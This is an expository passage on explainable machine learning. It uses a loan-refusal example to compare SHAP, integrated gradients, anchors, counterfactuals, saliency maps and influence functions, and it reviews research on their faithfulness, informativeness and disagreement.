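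Integrated gradients gave the same numbers as SHAP, but the two methods don't always agree. Suppose a lender sets a loan limit equal to the smaller of two figures, one based on the applicant's income and the other on the value of their house. The income figure is 1, the house figure is 3, and the baseline for both is 0. Integrated gradients credits the whole limit of 1 to the income figure, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline. SHAP credits half to each figure, because the limit stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function as an example and call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

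Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only values of their type with three properties. The values add up to the output, a missing feature gets 0, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of the other features. The proof assumes a definition of a missing feature, and most of the user's choices are about that definition.

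The computation needed for an exact calculation grows quickly, because M features form 2ᴹ sets. Three features form eight sets, but 30 form more than a billion. Grouping the features reduces the number of sets. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses six groups, so each comparison requires only 64 runs of the model. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, instead runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the result approaches the Shapley values.

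### Compared with whom?

The refused applicant's SHAP values depend heavily on the baseline. If he wants to know why he did worse than last year, the right baseline is last year's application. Some users instead choose a baseline with every feature set to 0.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Debt | Area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (income 3, debt 1) | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
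| The same man last year (income 4, debt 2) | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Zero income and zero debt | −4 | +4 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

All three rows are correct. His income hurt him compared with the average applicant and helped him compared with someone who earns nothing. A lender could truthfully write "your income contributed +4" in a refusal letter, but the applicant would probably misunderstand it.

Researchers who apply SHAP to credit have addressed the problem of choosing whom to compare an applicant with. *Do not explain without context* (2021) compares one borrower with all applicants, with defaulters and with people who repaid, and treats each comparison as answering a different question. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) compares an applicant called Ruth with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. The amount she asked for was above the group's average but seems to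 have slightly helped her, while the length of the loan, about double the average, counted heavily against her. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* also compares refused applicants with people who passed, and acknowledges that neither of its two ways of choosing those people follows from the Shapley formula. People usually contrast a refusal with an approval, so successful applicants seem a sensible comparison, but that choice depends on a judgement about the question being asked, which cannot be calculated.

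A baseline of zeros can also make a feature's value depend on how the feature is coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a model that uses gender, where 1 could stand for either men or women. Being male gets a value of 0 if 1 means women and −10 if 1 means men. With the average as the baseline, the value is the same under both codings.

Users must also decide how to fill in missing features when features are related. Suppose people in areas with index 3 have an average income of 2, debt is unrelated to income or area, and an applicant from such an area has income 2 and debt 1. Model A scores him −1. The worked example uses interventional SHAP, which fills in income from the whole reference group, regardless of area. It assigns −2 to income and 0 to area. Conditional SHAP fills in income from people in the same area. If his area is added first, the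 expected score falls by 2, and adding his income then changes nothing. If his income is added first, it accounts for the whole drop. Averaging over the two orders assigns −1 to income and −1 to area, even though area isn't in the formula.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, then assumed independent features to simplify the calculation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the interventional version as widely used. The interventional version is better for a regulator who wants to know whether the formula contains area, while the conditional version suits someone who wants to know what an applicant's area indicates about his likely score. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) warns that such choices can change the results in kind as well as in size.

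Finally, the user decides which output to explain. Suppose the user explains the approval decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, with the average applicant as the baseline. Changing either income or debt to the refused applicant's value turns approval into refusal, so each feature gets −½. The two features matter equally to the decision, although income mattered twice as much as debt to the score. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the sign of a feature's value and the most important feature could both change depending on whether the output explained was a model's probability, the log-odds of that probability, or its accept-or-reject decision.

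### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is almost always enough to produce the model's decision. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin explained a model of 400 decision trees that predicted whether loans would go bad. For one loan that the model predicted would go bad, the anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or lower. For another that it predicted would be good, the anchor was a FICO score between 649 and 699 and a loan between $5,400 and $10,000.

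A rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying it that get the same decision as the applicant, and Ribeiro and colleagues required at least 95%. Its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to everyone. It tries adding each condition that is true of the applicant, generates cases that satisfy the longer rule, and runs the model on them to estimate the precision. It keeps the most promising rule and repeats these steps until the generated cases give strong evidence that the precision is high enough. A fuller version keeps several candidates at once and prefers the one with the most coverage.

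Under model A, "income is at most 2" is a perfect anchor for the refused applicant, because nobody who satisfies it can score above 0, even with no debt. "Income is at most 3 and debt is at least 2" is also perfect. Which rule covers more people depends on who applies, so the user's choice of sample affects the result here too. The first rule doesn't include debt, although debt lowered his score, because his income alone was enough for a refusal.

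An anchor shows which inputs it applies to, but LIME's weights do not. In one film-review example, LIME gives "not" a positive weight because the sentence calls a film "not bad", and a reader might expect "not" to be positive in "not good" as well. The anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad", so it applies only to sentences that contain both.

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) describe a local explanation as a region around the input and a simple model that should match the original model there. For an anchor, the region is a box and the simple model gives the same decision everywhere in it. For a gradient, the region is a small ball and the simple model is a weighted sum. The two authors found no such region for SHAP. This makes sense because SHAP mixes the applicant's values with other people's, and the mixtures may not resemble any real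 person.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have led to a different result. Their example is an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that the lender would have offered a loan at £45,000. The nearest counterfactual to an input x is the input x′ that solves this problem:

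minimise d(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

where d is a measure of distance that the user chooses. In practice, Wachter and colleagues search for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

One method of finding a counterfactual, a nearby input that gets a different decision, searches for the input that minimises the sum of two terms. The first term, weighted by λ, penalises missing the target output, and the second penalises moving far from the original input. The method raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Because the search can get stuck, the method repeats it from several random starting points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternatives. The search may still miss the nearest input. Günther and colleagues distinguish a strong counterfactual, which is the input nearest to the original that gets the other decision,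 from a weak one, which is any input that gets the other decision.

The refused applicant needs 2 more points to reach a score of 0. Take the ordinary straight-line distance, √((change in income)² + (change in debt)²). For a weighted sum, the shortest way to gain points is to change each feature in proportion to its weight:

change = weight × points needed ÷ sum of squared weights

The squared weights add up to 4 + 1 = 5, so income changes by 2 × 2 ÷ 5 = +0.8 and debt by −1 × 2 ÷ 5 = −0.4. His new score would be 5.6 − 1.6 − 4 = 0, exactly on the decision boundary, so he would need slightly larger changes to get the loan.

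### Why the two answers differ

SHAP gave this applicant −2 for income and −1 for debt. These values are in points of score, and they add up to −3, the difference between his score and the average applicant's. The counterfactual changes his income by +0.8 and his debt by −0.4, each in its own units, which would close the 2-point gap between his score and the boundary.

The counterfactual and the SHAP values still disagree after the counterfactual is converted into points. The rise in income is worth 1.6 points and the fall in debt 0.4, a ratio of four to one, while the SHAP values have a ratio of two to one. He differs from the average by one unit in each feature, so his SHAP values have the same ratio as the weights. The counterfactual makes a larger change in the feature with the larger weight, and converting to points then multiplies that change by the larger weight.

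The difference is clearer for someone with income 2 and debt 1, who scores −1. His debt is average, so its SHAP value is 0, but his nearest counterfactual raises income by 0.4 and lowers debt by 0.2. His debt doesn't explain why he scored worse than average, but reducing it would still help. An applicant who reads SHAP values as advice could easily miss this.

### Which changes count as small

Minimizing straight-line distance tends to spread a change over many features. If the lender adds up the absolute changes instead, the smallest change that gains the refused applicant 2 points is to raise income by 1 and leave debt alone. The total change is 1, compared with 1.2 for the earlier answer. Wachter and colleagues wanted this sort of result because advice about one feature is easier to follow.

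They also recommend dividing each change by how much the feature typically varies, because a unit of debt may be a much smaller step than a unit of income. They measure variation by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the median value. If this is 3 for debt and 1 for income, removing all 2 units of debt counts as a change of 2/3, while raising income by 1 counts as a change of 1. The nearest point on the boundary then has no debt and the same income, though he would still need slightly more income to get above 0.

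An experiment on law students' grades shows how an unsuitable distance measure can produce meaningless or unrealistic explanations. A network predicted first-year grades from an admissions test score, an earlier grade average and race, which the data coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. One black student had a grade average of 3.3, a test score of 28 and a below-average prediction. With plain squared distance, the nearest way to reach an average prediction included changing race to −0.3, which is meaningless. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1 for race, the result was a hypothetical white student with a test score of 28.9 and a grade average of 5.3, far outside the usual range. With the distance they recommended, it was a white student with the original grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 33.5. This result is at least intelligible, and it also showed that the network's predictions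 depended on race.

The user must also say which features may change. If the refused applicant can't raise his income, he has no counterfactual under model A, because paying off his debt only gets him to 0. Under model B (score = 2 × income − debt − area − 3), his nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance raises income by about 0.67 and lowers both debt and area by about 0.33. If the lender fixes area because applicants can't change where they live, the nearest counterfactual raises income by 0.8 and lowers debt by 0.4, the same as under model A. Fixing area might make the advice more practical, but it also removes the only sign that area affected the score. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected feature unchanged doesn't show that the feature was irrelevant.

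### Heat maps for images

An image is an input with many features, one for each colour value of each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made heat maps from plain gradients. They calculated how fast the score for a class, such as "dog", would change with each colour value, then coloured each pixel by its largest rate of change, ignoring signs. Grad-CAM, whose heat maps helped people in the husky experiment, also uses gradients.

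Another approach is to cover part of the image, run the model again and measure how far the score falls. Repeating this across the image shows which parts matter most to the score. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used this kind of test, which is the image equivalent of removing a word from a message. LIME is similar, but it greys out random combinations of patches and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores.

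Explanation tools also depend on a choice of what counts as "nothing there". Covering a patch with grey treats grey as that blank. The integrated gradients method usually starts from a black image and multiplies by each pixel's difference from that baseline, so a black pixel always gets a score of 0. A black cat's fur would therefore get almost no credit for the label "cat", even if the network relied on it.

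### Explanations by training examples

The applicant might also ask which past borrowers led the model to refuse him. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, turn this into a counterfactual about training: how would the model's output change if one training example had been missing? The direct way to find out is to delete the example and train the model again, which is far too slow to repeat for every example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

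change in error on the applicant ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(applicant)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(borrower)

Here n is the number of training examples. Each ∇L lists how the error on one person, the borrower or the applicant, would change with each of the model's weights. H is a table of how the total error curves around the trained weights, and it accounts for how much the other examples limit the change in those weights when the borrower is deleted. A large positive result means that deleting the borrower would worsen the model's prediction for the applicant.

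Koh and Liang compared these estimates with actual retraining on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and the two matched closely for the 500 most influential training images. The theory assumes that training has found the single best set of weights. This is generally untrue of deep networks, but Koh and Liang found the estimates still useful there.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods closely parallel the ones for features. Deleting a borrower and retraining corresponds to covering a patch of an image. Data Shapley averages a borrower's effect over many subsets of the training data, as SHAP does with features, and datamodels fit a weighted sum over training examples, as LIME does over words. The same paper reports that eight well-known feature methods, including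 LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a simple function near an input and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. So when two of these tools disagree, a sensible first step is to check whether they used the same neighbourhood and baseline.

### Who can run each method

Some of these methods work for anyone who can submit inputs and see outputs, while others require a copy of the model.

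| Method | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Gradients and integrated gradients | The model's weights |
| LIME and covering parts of an image | Outputs only |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs, plus a baseline or reference group |
| Deep SHAP, a faster version for networks | The weights, plus a baseline or reference group |
| Anchors | Outputs, plus a way to generate realistic cases |
| Counterfactuals | Outputs only for a slow search; the weights for a faster one |
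| Influence functions | The weights and the training data |

Someone without the model's weights can still estimate a gradient by changing each feature slightly and rerunning the model, but an image of 100 by 100 pixels would take at least 10,000 runs. Wachter and colleagues' title describes explanations "without opening the black box", and the applicant never has to look inside the model. But they found their counterfactuals with an optimiser that uses gradients, so whoever runs their search needs the weights.

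A police force that can access a company's model only through an API could use LIME, Kernel SHAP or anchors if the company allows enough requests. It could not run integrated gradients or influence functions without the company's help. An applicant refused a loan usually has only one input and one output, which isn't enough for any of these methods, so they depend on the lender to choose the tool, the baseline and the distance measure.

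## What a generated explanation does and does not establish

Suppose the lender chooses a sensible tool and baseline, runs the tool correctly and sends the result to the refused applicant. The applicant still has to work out what he can conclude from it about the model.

### Four properties that can come apart

People who call an explanation good may mean any of four things:

- **Faithfulness:** it agrees with what the model computes or does.
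- **Plausibility:** it convinces the reader.
- **Completeness:** it leaves out nothing that matters to the reader's question.
- **Stability:** similar inputs get similar explanations.

Suppose the lender uses model B (score = 2 × income − debt − area − 3) and tells the applicant with income 2, debt 2 and area index 1 that his income and debt put him 3 points below the average applicant. This explanation is faithful, but a regulator would find it incomplete because it omits area. If the lender instead told everyone it refused that their debt was too high, the explanation would be perfectly stable and often plausible, but false for anyone with no debt.

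A faithful explanation can also be unstable. In the small network from earlier, the score depends on how far income exceeds debt. Suppose the lender refuses two almost identical applicants, both with debt 1, but one with income 1.1 and the other with income 0.9. The gradient for income is 2 for the first applicant and 0 for the second, so a small raise would help only the first.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, considers instability a structural fault of explanations produced after the fact, because they approximate a complex function with a simpler one. He thinks an explanation that varies arbitrarily across similar cases is worse than none where the law requires consistent reasoning. The criticism is fair for tools whose answers change with each random sample. But the two gradients above differ because the network treats the two applicants differently, and smoothing out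 the difference would make the explanations less faithful.

Faithfulness isn't enough either, because a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. Günther and colleagues give the example of an "explanation" that just repeats the model's output. The lender would be doing this if it explained a score of −2 by saying that the score was −2.

### An attribution of zero

SHAP gives the refused applicant the same values under both loan models. The average applicant has income 3, debt 1 and area 1, and each value is the weight times the applicant's difference from that average:

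| | Income | Debt | Area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 × (2 − 3) = −2 | −1 × (2 − 1) = −1 | 0 × (1 − 1) = 0 | −3 |
| Model B | 2 × (2 − 3) = −2 | −1 × (2 − 1) = −1 | −1 × (1 − 1) = 0 | −3 |

Area gets 0 under model A because the model doesn't use it, and 0 under model B because the applicant's area is average. The applicant can't tell from the explanation which reason applies. Both rows are faithful, so the lender hasn't misled him, but he would be wrong to conclude that his area could not affect a decision.

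Looking at more people can help, but it is not always enough. An applicant from an area with index 3 gets −2 for area under model B and 0 under model A. Researchers often average the absolute SHAP values over a whole data set and discard the features with the smallest averages. However, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) proved in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a feature can have a SHAP value of 0 for every person in the data even though the model's output depends on it.

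Their example is a function on a ring, which they found with an optimisation program, but a smaller one shows the same thing. Suppose a lender's model uses only area and whether the applicant rents or owns a home. A quarter of applicants are tenants in area 1, a quarter are tenants in area 2, and half are owners in area 3. The model gives these scores:

| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
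| Tenant | −1 | 1 | 0 (no such applicants) |
| Owner | 3 (no such applicants) | −3 (no such applicants) | 0 |

The lender approves tenants in area 2 and refuses tenants in area 1, so area alone decides whether a tenant gets a loan. For a tenant in area 1, if SHAP adds his area first, it combines area 1 with everyone's housing, half tenants and half owners, which raises the average score from 0 to (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1. If it adds his area after his housing, the score falls from 0 to −1. The two changes, +1 and −1, average to 0. For tenants in area 2 the signs are reversed, and for owners in area 3 both changes are 0. SHAP therefore gives area a value of 0 for every real applicant.

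The cancellation depends on the scores of owners in areas 1 and 2, who don't exist. Interventional SHAP still runs the model on such combinations, where its output can be anything without affecting a real decision. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values. This creates some owners in area 1, and area gets a value of 2 for them. They proved that if a feature gets 0 for every combination that shuffling could produce, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature for any of those combinations. A small average SHAP value over the shuffled data also justifies discarding the feature, even if the values come from Kernel SHAP and approximate the exact ones poorly.

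### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues, in the November 2026 version of their paper, ask a more general question: after seeing an explanation, what does a person know about the model that she did not already know from its output? They start with F, the set of models she considers possible. Suppose the real model is f and the applicant is x₀. Two smaller sets follow:

- F_predict contains every model g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀).
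- F_explain contains every model in F_predict for which the explanation at x₀ would also be valid.

If F_explain is smaller than F_predict, the explanation is non-trivial, because it has ruled out at least one model. To be informative, it must also narrow the scores that other applicants could receive. Specifically, for some sample size, there must be a positive probability of drawing a random sample of other applicants for which the models in F_explain give fewer different lists of scores than the models in F_predict.

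Suppose a regulator knows only that the lender uses model A or model B. The refused applicant's score is −2 under both, so F_predict contains both models. His SHAP values are also the same under both, so F_explain contains both too, and the SHAP explanation is trivial. His gradient would show which model the lender uses, because it is (2, −1, 0) under A and (2, −1, −1) under B. If applicants come from various areas, a sample will probably include someone whom the models score differently, so the gradient is informative.

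How much someone learns from an explanation depends on what she already knows. A regulator who knew only that the score was some weighted sum could work out the weights on income and debt from the same SHAP values.

For a decision tree, a gradient explanation can be non-trivial without being informative. A tree's output is constant between its cut-off points, so its gradient is almost always 0. A gradient of 0 rules out trees with a cut-off exactly at the applicant's value, but for any sample, another tree could have a cut-off very slightly away from that value and make the same predictions for everyone in the sample.

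Günther and colleagues proved the following results, in which "depth" is the largest number of questions a tree asks about one applicant:

| Method | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the gradient's size; all polynomials | Functions with limits on the gradient's size and on how fast it changes; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
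| SHAP (interventional) | Trees of any depth; sums of such trees with one feature each | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchors with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchors without exceptions | None of the classes tested | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactuals that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous and differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions with a known limit on how fast the score changes, if the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |
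| Nearest counterfactuals | None of the classes tested | Trees of any depth; continuous and differentiable functions |

The negative results share the idea that if a model may be arbitrarily complicated, someone can alter it in a tiny region to produce any desired explanation without changing its prediction for anyone in a given sample. Changing the function very close to the applicant is enough to change a gradient. SHAP is harder to manipulate because it also uses distant inputs, but it depends only on the model's average prediction and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can match any finite sample without changing its predictions for those inputs.

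Günther and colleagues proved that in these cases the methods remain uninformative for any finite number of explanations, provided the anchors do not overlap. Even with a million SHAP explanations of an arbitrarily deep tree, a regulator could not safely rule out any pattern of predictions consistent with them.

A reader can learn about more than the case an explanation describes if he knows a limit on the model's complexity. Suppose the lender uses model A (score = 2 × income − debt − 4) and tells the refused applicant that he would have scored 2 with income 4 and debt 2. If the model could be anything, he learns only about that one point. If the lender also guarantees that the score never changes by more than 2.24 per unit of straight-line distance, he knows that everyone within 2 ÷ 2.24 ≈ 0.89 of that point gets a loan, because nobody that close could score 0 or less.

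A nearest counterfactual describes a whole region around an applicant. If the closest approved point is 0.89 away, the lender refuses everyone closer than that. An anchor without exceptions also covers a whole region, because everyone who meets its conditions gets the same decision. But the usual tools can rarely guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest one or that an anchor has no exceptions, so people mostly get weaker explanations.

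These results apply only when the standard is certainty, so they are less damaging than they may sound. A regulator may have good reason to think that a lender's network is fairly smooth, even without proof, and could then learn something from a gradient. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future work. Their theorems cover only tabular data, such as the columns of a loan application, not images, text or language models.

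The positive results are weak too. A tree of depth 30 can have 2³⁰ end points, more than a billion, and the proof that SHAP is informative for such trees relies on a sample larger than that. "Informative" can therefore mean very little in practice, and Günther and colleagues say it is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a narrower question that an applicant might actually ask: would a small rise in my income raise my score or lower it? They treat this as a test between two hypotheses, in which the user sees only the attributions. Their theorem has three conditions:

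1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Here "complete" means only that the attributions add up to the output's difference from the baseline average. "Linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
2. The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes at least some values outside the small range that the user is asking about.
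3. The set of possible models is rich enough to include both of the behaviours being compared inside that range, joined to simple functions made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Under these conditions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right about any model of the first kind, and sensitivity is the lowest chance for the second kind. If she is right at least 80% of the time about every model in which more income helps, there is some model in which more income hurts and she is right at most 20% of the time. She could do equally well by ignoring the attributions and saying "helps" with a probability of 80%.

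An example with one feature shows why. The applicant has an income of 2, and the baseline is someone with an income of 3. In the first model, the score is income − 3. In the second, the score is 1 − income up to an income of 2.25, then rises in a straight line to 0 at an income of 3. The applicant scores −1 and the baseline scores 0 in both models. The attribution must equal the difference between these scores, so it is also −1 in both. But raising the applicant's income by 0.2 raises the score to −0.8 in the first model and lowers it to −1.2 in the second.

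A lender could break the third condition by guaranteeing that more income never lowers a score, but the applicant would then know the answer without an explanation. The gradient also distinguishes the two models, since it is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that gradients are reliable for such questions when the change is small enough. The finding that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions is consistent with this proof because it concerns predictions for a random sample of other people, who may all be too far from the applicant for his gradient to apply.

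The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions indicated the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed about as well as guessing on the images.

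The experiments on direction are less conclusive than the theorem because they used one simple reading of the attributions, which is that the higher the number, the better it is to increase the feature. That reading fails for the refused applicant, whose income has a SHAP value of −2 because it is below average, even though raising it would help him. If the model is a weighted sum, he could recover the correct weight of 2 by dividing −2 by −1, the difference between his income and the average. Integrated gradients may have done better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum partly because no applicant can be below that baseline. The theorem also covers more sophisticated readings, but the experiments did not test them. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, and few people use a heat map to ask about one pixel.

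Bilodeau and colleagues' advice is to define the question precisely and then put it to the model directly by running it on altered inputs. If the model's output can't change faster than some rate L, they show that n random trials can detect whether it responds to a feature with no false alarms and a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the range over which the user varies the feature and ε is the smallest response that matters. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect a response at least 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. That is affordable for someone with the model, but perhaps not for someone who pays for each request. For the two loan models, a regulator needs only two runs: moving the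 refused applicant to an area with index 3 leaves his score at −2 under model A and lowers it to −4 under model B.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers can't look up the correct explanation of a deep network, so they test an explanation's faithfulness indirectly. One way is to alter the features it ranks highest and check whether the output changes more than when other features are altered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a version for images called an insertion curve. The tester starts with a blurred image, restores its parts from highest attribution to lowest, and plots the model's output after each step. If the explanation is faithful, the output should rise quickly. A deletion curve starts with the original image and removes parts in the same order, so the output should fall quickly.

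The same test works on model A. The average applicant scores 1. Giving her the refused applicant's income first, as his SHAP values suggest, lowers the score to −1, and then changing her debt lowers it to −2. An explanation that ranked debt first would do worse, because the first change would lower the score only to 0. But the SHAP explanation does equally well on this test under model B, so the test can't detect that the explanation omits the effect of area.

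A half-blurred photograph is also unlike the images the network was trained on, so the output may change simply because the image is strange. Testers can avoid this by deleting the top-ranked features from the training data and retraining the model. But this tests a new model instead of the original, and a customer who can only send requests to a company's model can't retrain it.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, 2025) looked for a different fault, in which a tool assigns importance to features that correlate with the output but do not affect it. In one test, they trained an image classifier and then added a bright pixel to the corner of every test image that had a particular label. The training images did not contain this pixel, but several tools, including LIME, assigned importance to it. They conclude that such tools can justify an output after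 the fact instead of showing how the model reached it.

That conclusion assumes that the model ignored the pixel. A network can respond to a feature that was absent from its training data, and a tool would then be correct to assign that feature importance. Exact interventional SHAP gives 0 to any feature that never changes the output, so an approximation error or a real response seems at least as likely an explanation for SHAP's nonzero score. The proposed remedy, which checks whether attributions hold up when features are perturbed, reduced the paper's measure of the fault by only 1.8% on average.

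The best-known tests alter the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output end. If a heat map looks the same after the network has lost everything it learned, the map can't be showing what the network learned. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heat maps with those of the original network.

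Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative numbers while calculating the gradient, produced maps that hardly changed when the weights were randomized. The maps had convincing, sharp outlines that closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model. This is probably the clearest case of explanations that were plausible but not faithful.

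Later researchers accepted the basic idea and found problems with the tests:

- *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks guided backpropagation passed too, so its earlier failure may have come partly from the choice of images.
- Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that random noise gets an excellent score, since two noisy maps never look alike. They also found that guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients when they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.
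- Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reduced the noise by averaging maps over 50 slightly altered copies of each image. The largest gap between methods then shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. With a second repaired test, no method was consistently best.

Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map might not change much when only the later layers of a network are randomised. If the early layers ignore the lake behind a fisherman, the lake can't affect the output whatever the later layers do, so the map should leave the lake unmarked before and after. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, but passing this version isn't necessary, because a faithful map could fail it.

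Researchers still run the checks, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses one only as a complementary diagnostic, and its results depend heavily on the measure of similarity. After a network's last three layers were randomised, one method's maps were almost identical to the originals on two measures (about 0.99 and 1.00) but scored only 0.45 to 0.56 on a third. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reran the checks on several kinds of network and found that most methods did respond to random weights. But most gradient-based maps changed only slightly when the experimenters scrambled the pixels, even though such maps are meant to show where the important parts of an image are.

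### When two explanations disagree

People who can't test an explanation may check it against another one. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 21 had often seen different tools give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Most said that tools disagreed if they chose different top features, ranked them in a different order or gave them opposite signs.

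Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four data sets. One model was a network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven facts about a defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of these facts were negatively correlated for some defendants. The results varied a great deal with the data, though. On images divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.90. When the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of the responses people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

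Disagreement between two explanations doesn't show that either is wrong. Under model A, an applicant with income 1 and debt 3 has a gradient of 2 for income and −1 for debt, so income ranks first. Another method in the study multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, giving 2 for income and −3 for debt, so debt ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the first compares the features' effects per unit and the second compares their contributions to the score.

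Some later researchers tried to reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains a model both to be accurate and to make explanation tools agree about it. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) studies programs that summarise text and explores whether explaining a text in segments makes the tools agree more. Agreement between tools is weak evidence that an explanation is complete. With the average applicant as the baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients agree exactly for the refused applicant under model B, and both give area an attribution of 0.

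### The defence of post hoc explanations

Some critics conclude that doctors should not rely on post-hoc explanations at all. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) summarises their case. The critics share Rudin's objection that such explanations only approximate the model, and call the resulting understanding "ersatz". They add that even a perfect account of how the model reached a diagnosis would not show that the diagnosis was right, and that a reassuring explanation may make a doctor less careful.

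Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can help a doctor without replicating what the model does. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions on chest X-rays 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw heat maps as well as the AI's output. The radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its input changed.

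This is good evidence that explanations sometimes help, although Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which people did worse with explanations than without them. It is weaker evidence about whether explanations are faithful. A heat map that marks a shadow on the lung gives the radiologist something to examine, and she can judge the shadow herself, whether or not it determined the AI's output. A refused applicant has no equivalent of the X-ray, and can't tell by looking at his income whether it was the reason for the refusal.

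Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics hold AI to a higher standard than people. Human experts often can't describe how they reached a judgement, and their explanations can be biased or encourage overconfidence, yet hospitals rely on them. This is a reasonable objection to banning imperfect explanations. But Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that a stated reason can mislead people if it did not drive the decision. In their example, a manager says there is no budget for a proposal but really opposes it because it would change his job, so he will refuse again even if someone finds the money.

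Leonelli argues that someone who challenges a decision by disputing its LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation built by a separate procedure, not the model's reasoning. He proposes that experts write down the variables and their dependencies in advance, as a network of probabilities, and that a language model supply the facts from documents. People could then dispute a particular step. The proposal resembles using a language model to read bank statements and model A to score them. Leonelli admits that translating free text reliably into fixed variables remains unsolved.

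His objection doesn't apply to every explanation. If a lender tells an applicant that he would have got the loan with an income of 4, anyone with access to the model can enter that income and check. The statement is about the model itself, and the applicant can hold the lender to it. An explanation that contains such a claim can be useful even if the tool that produced it is unreliable, because the claim can be tested without trusting the tool.

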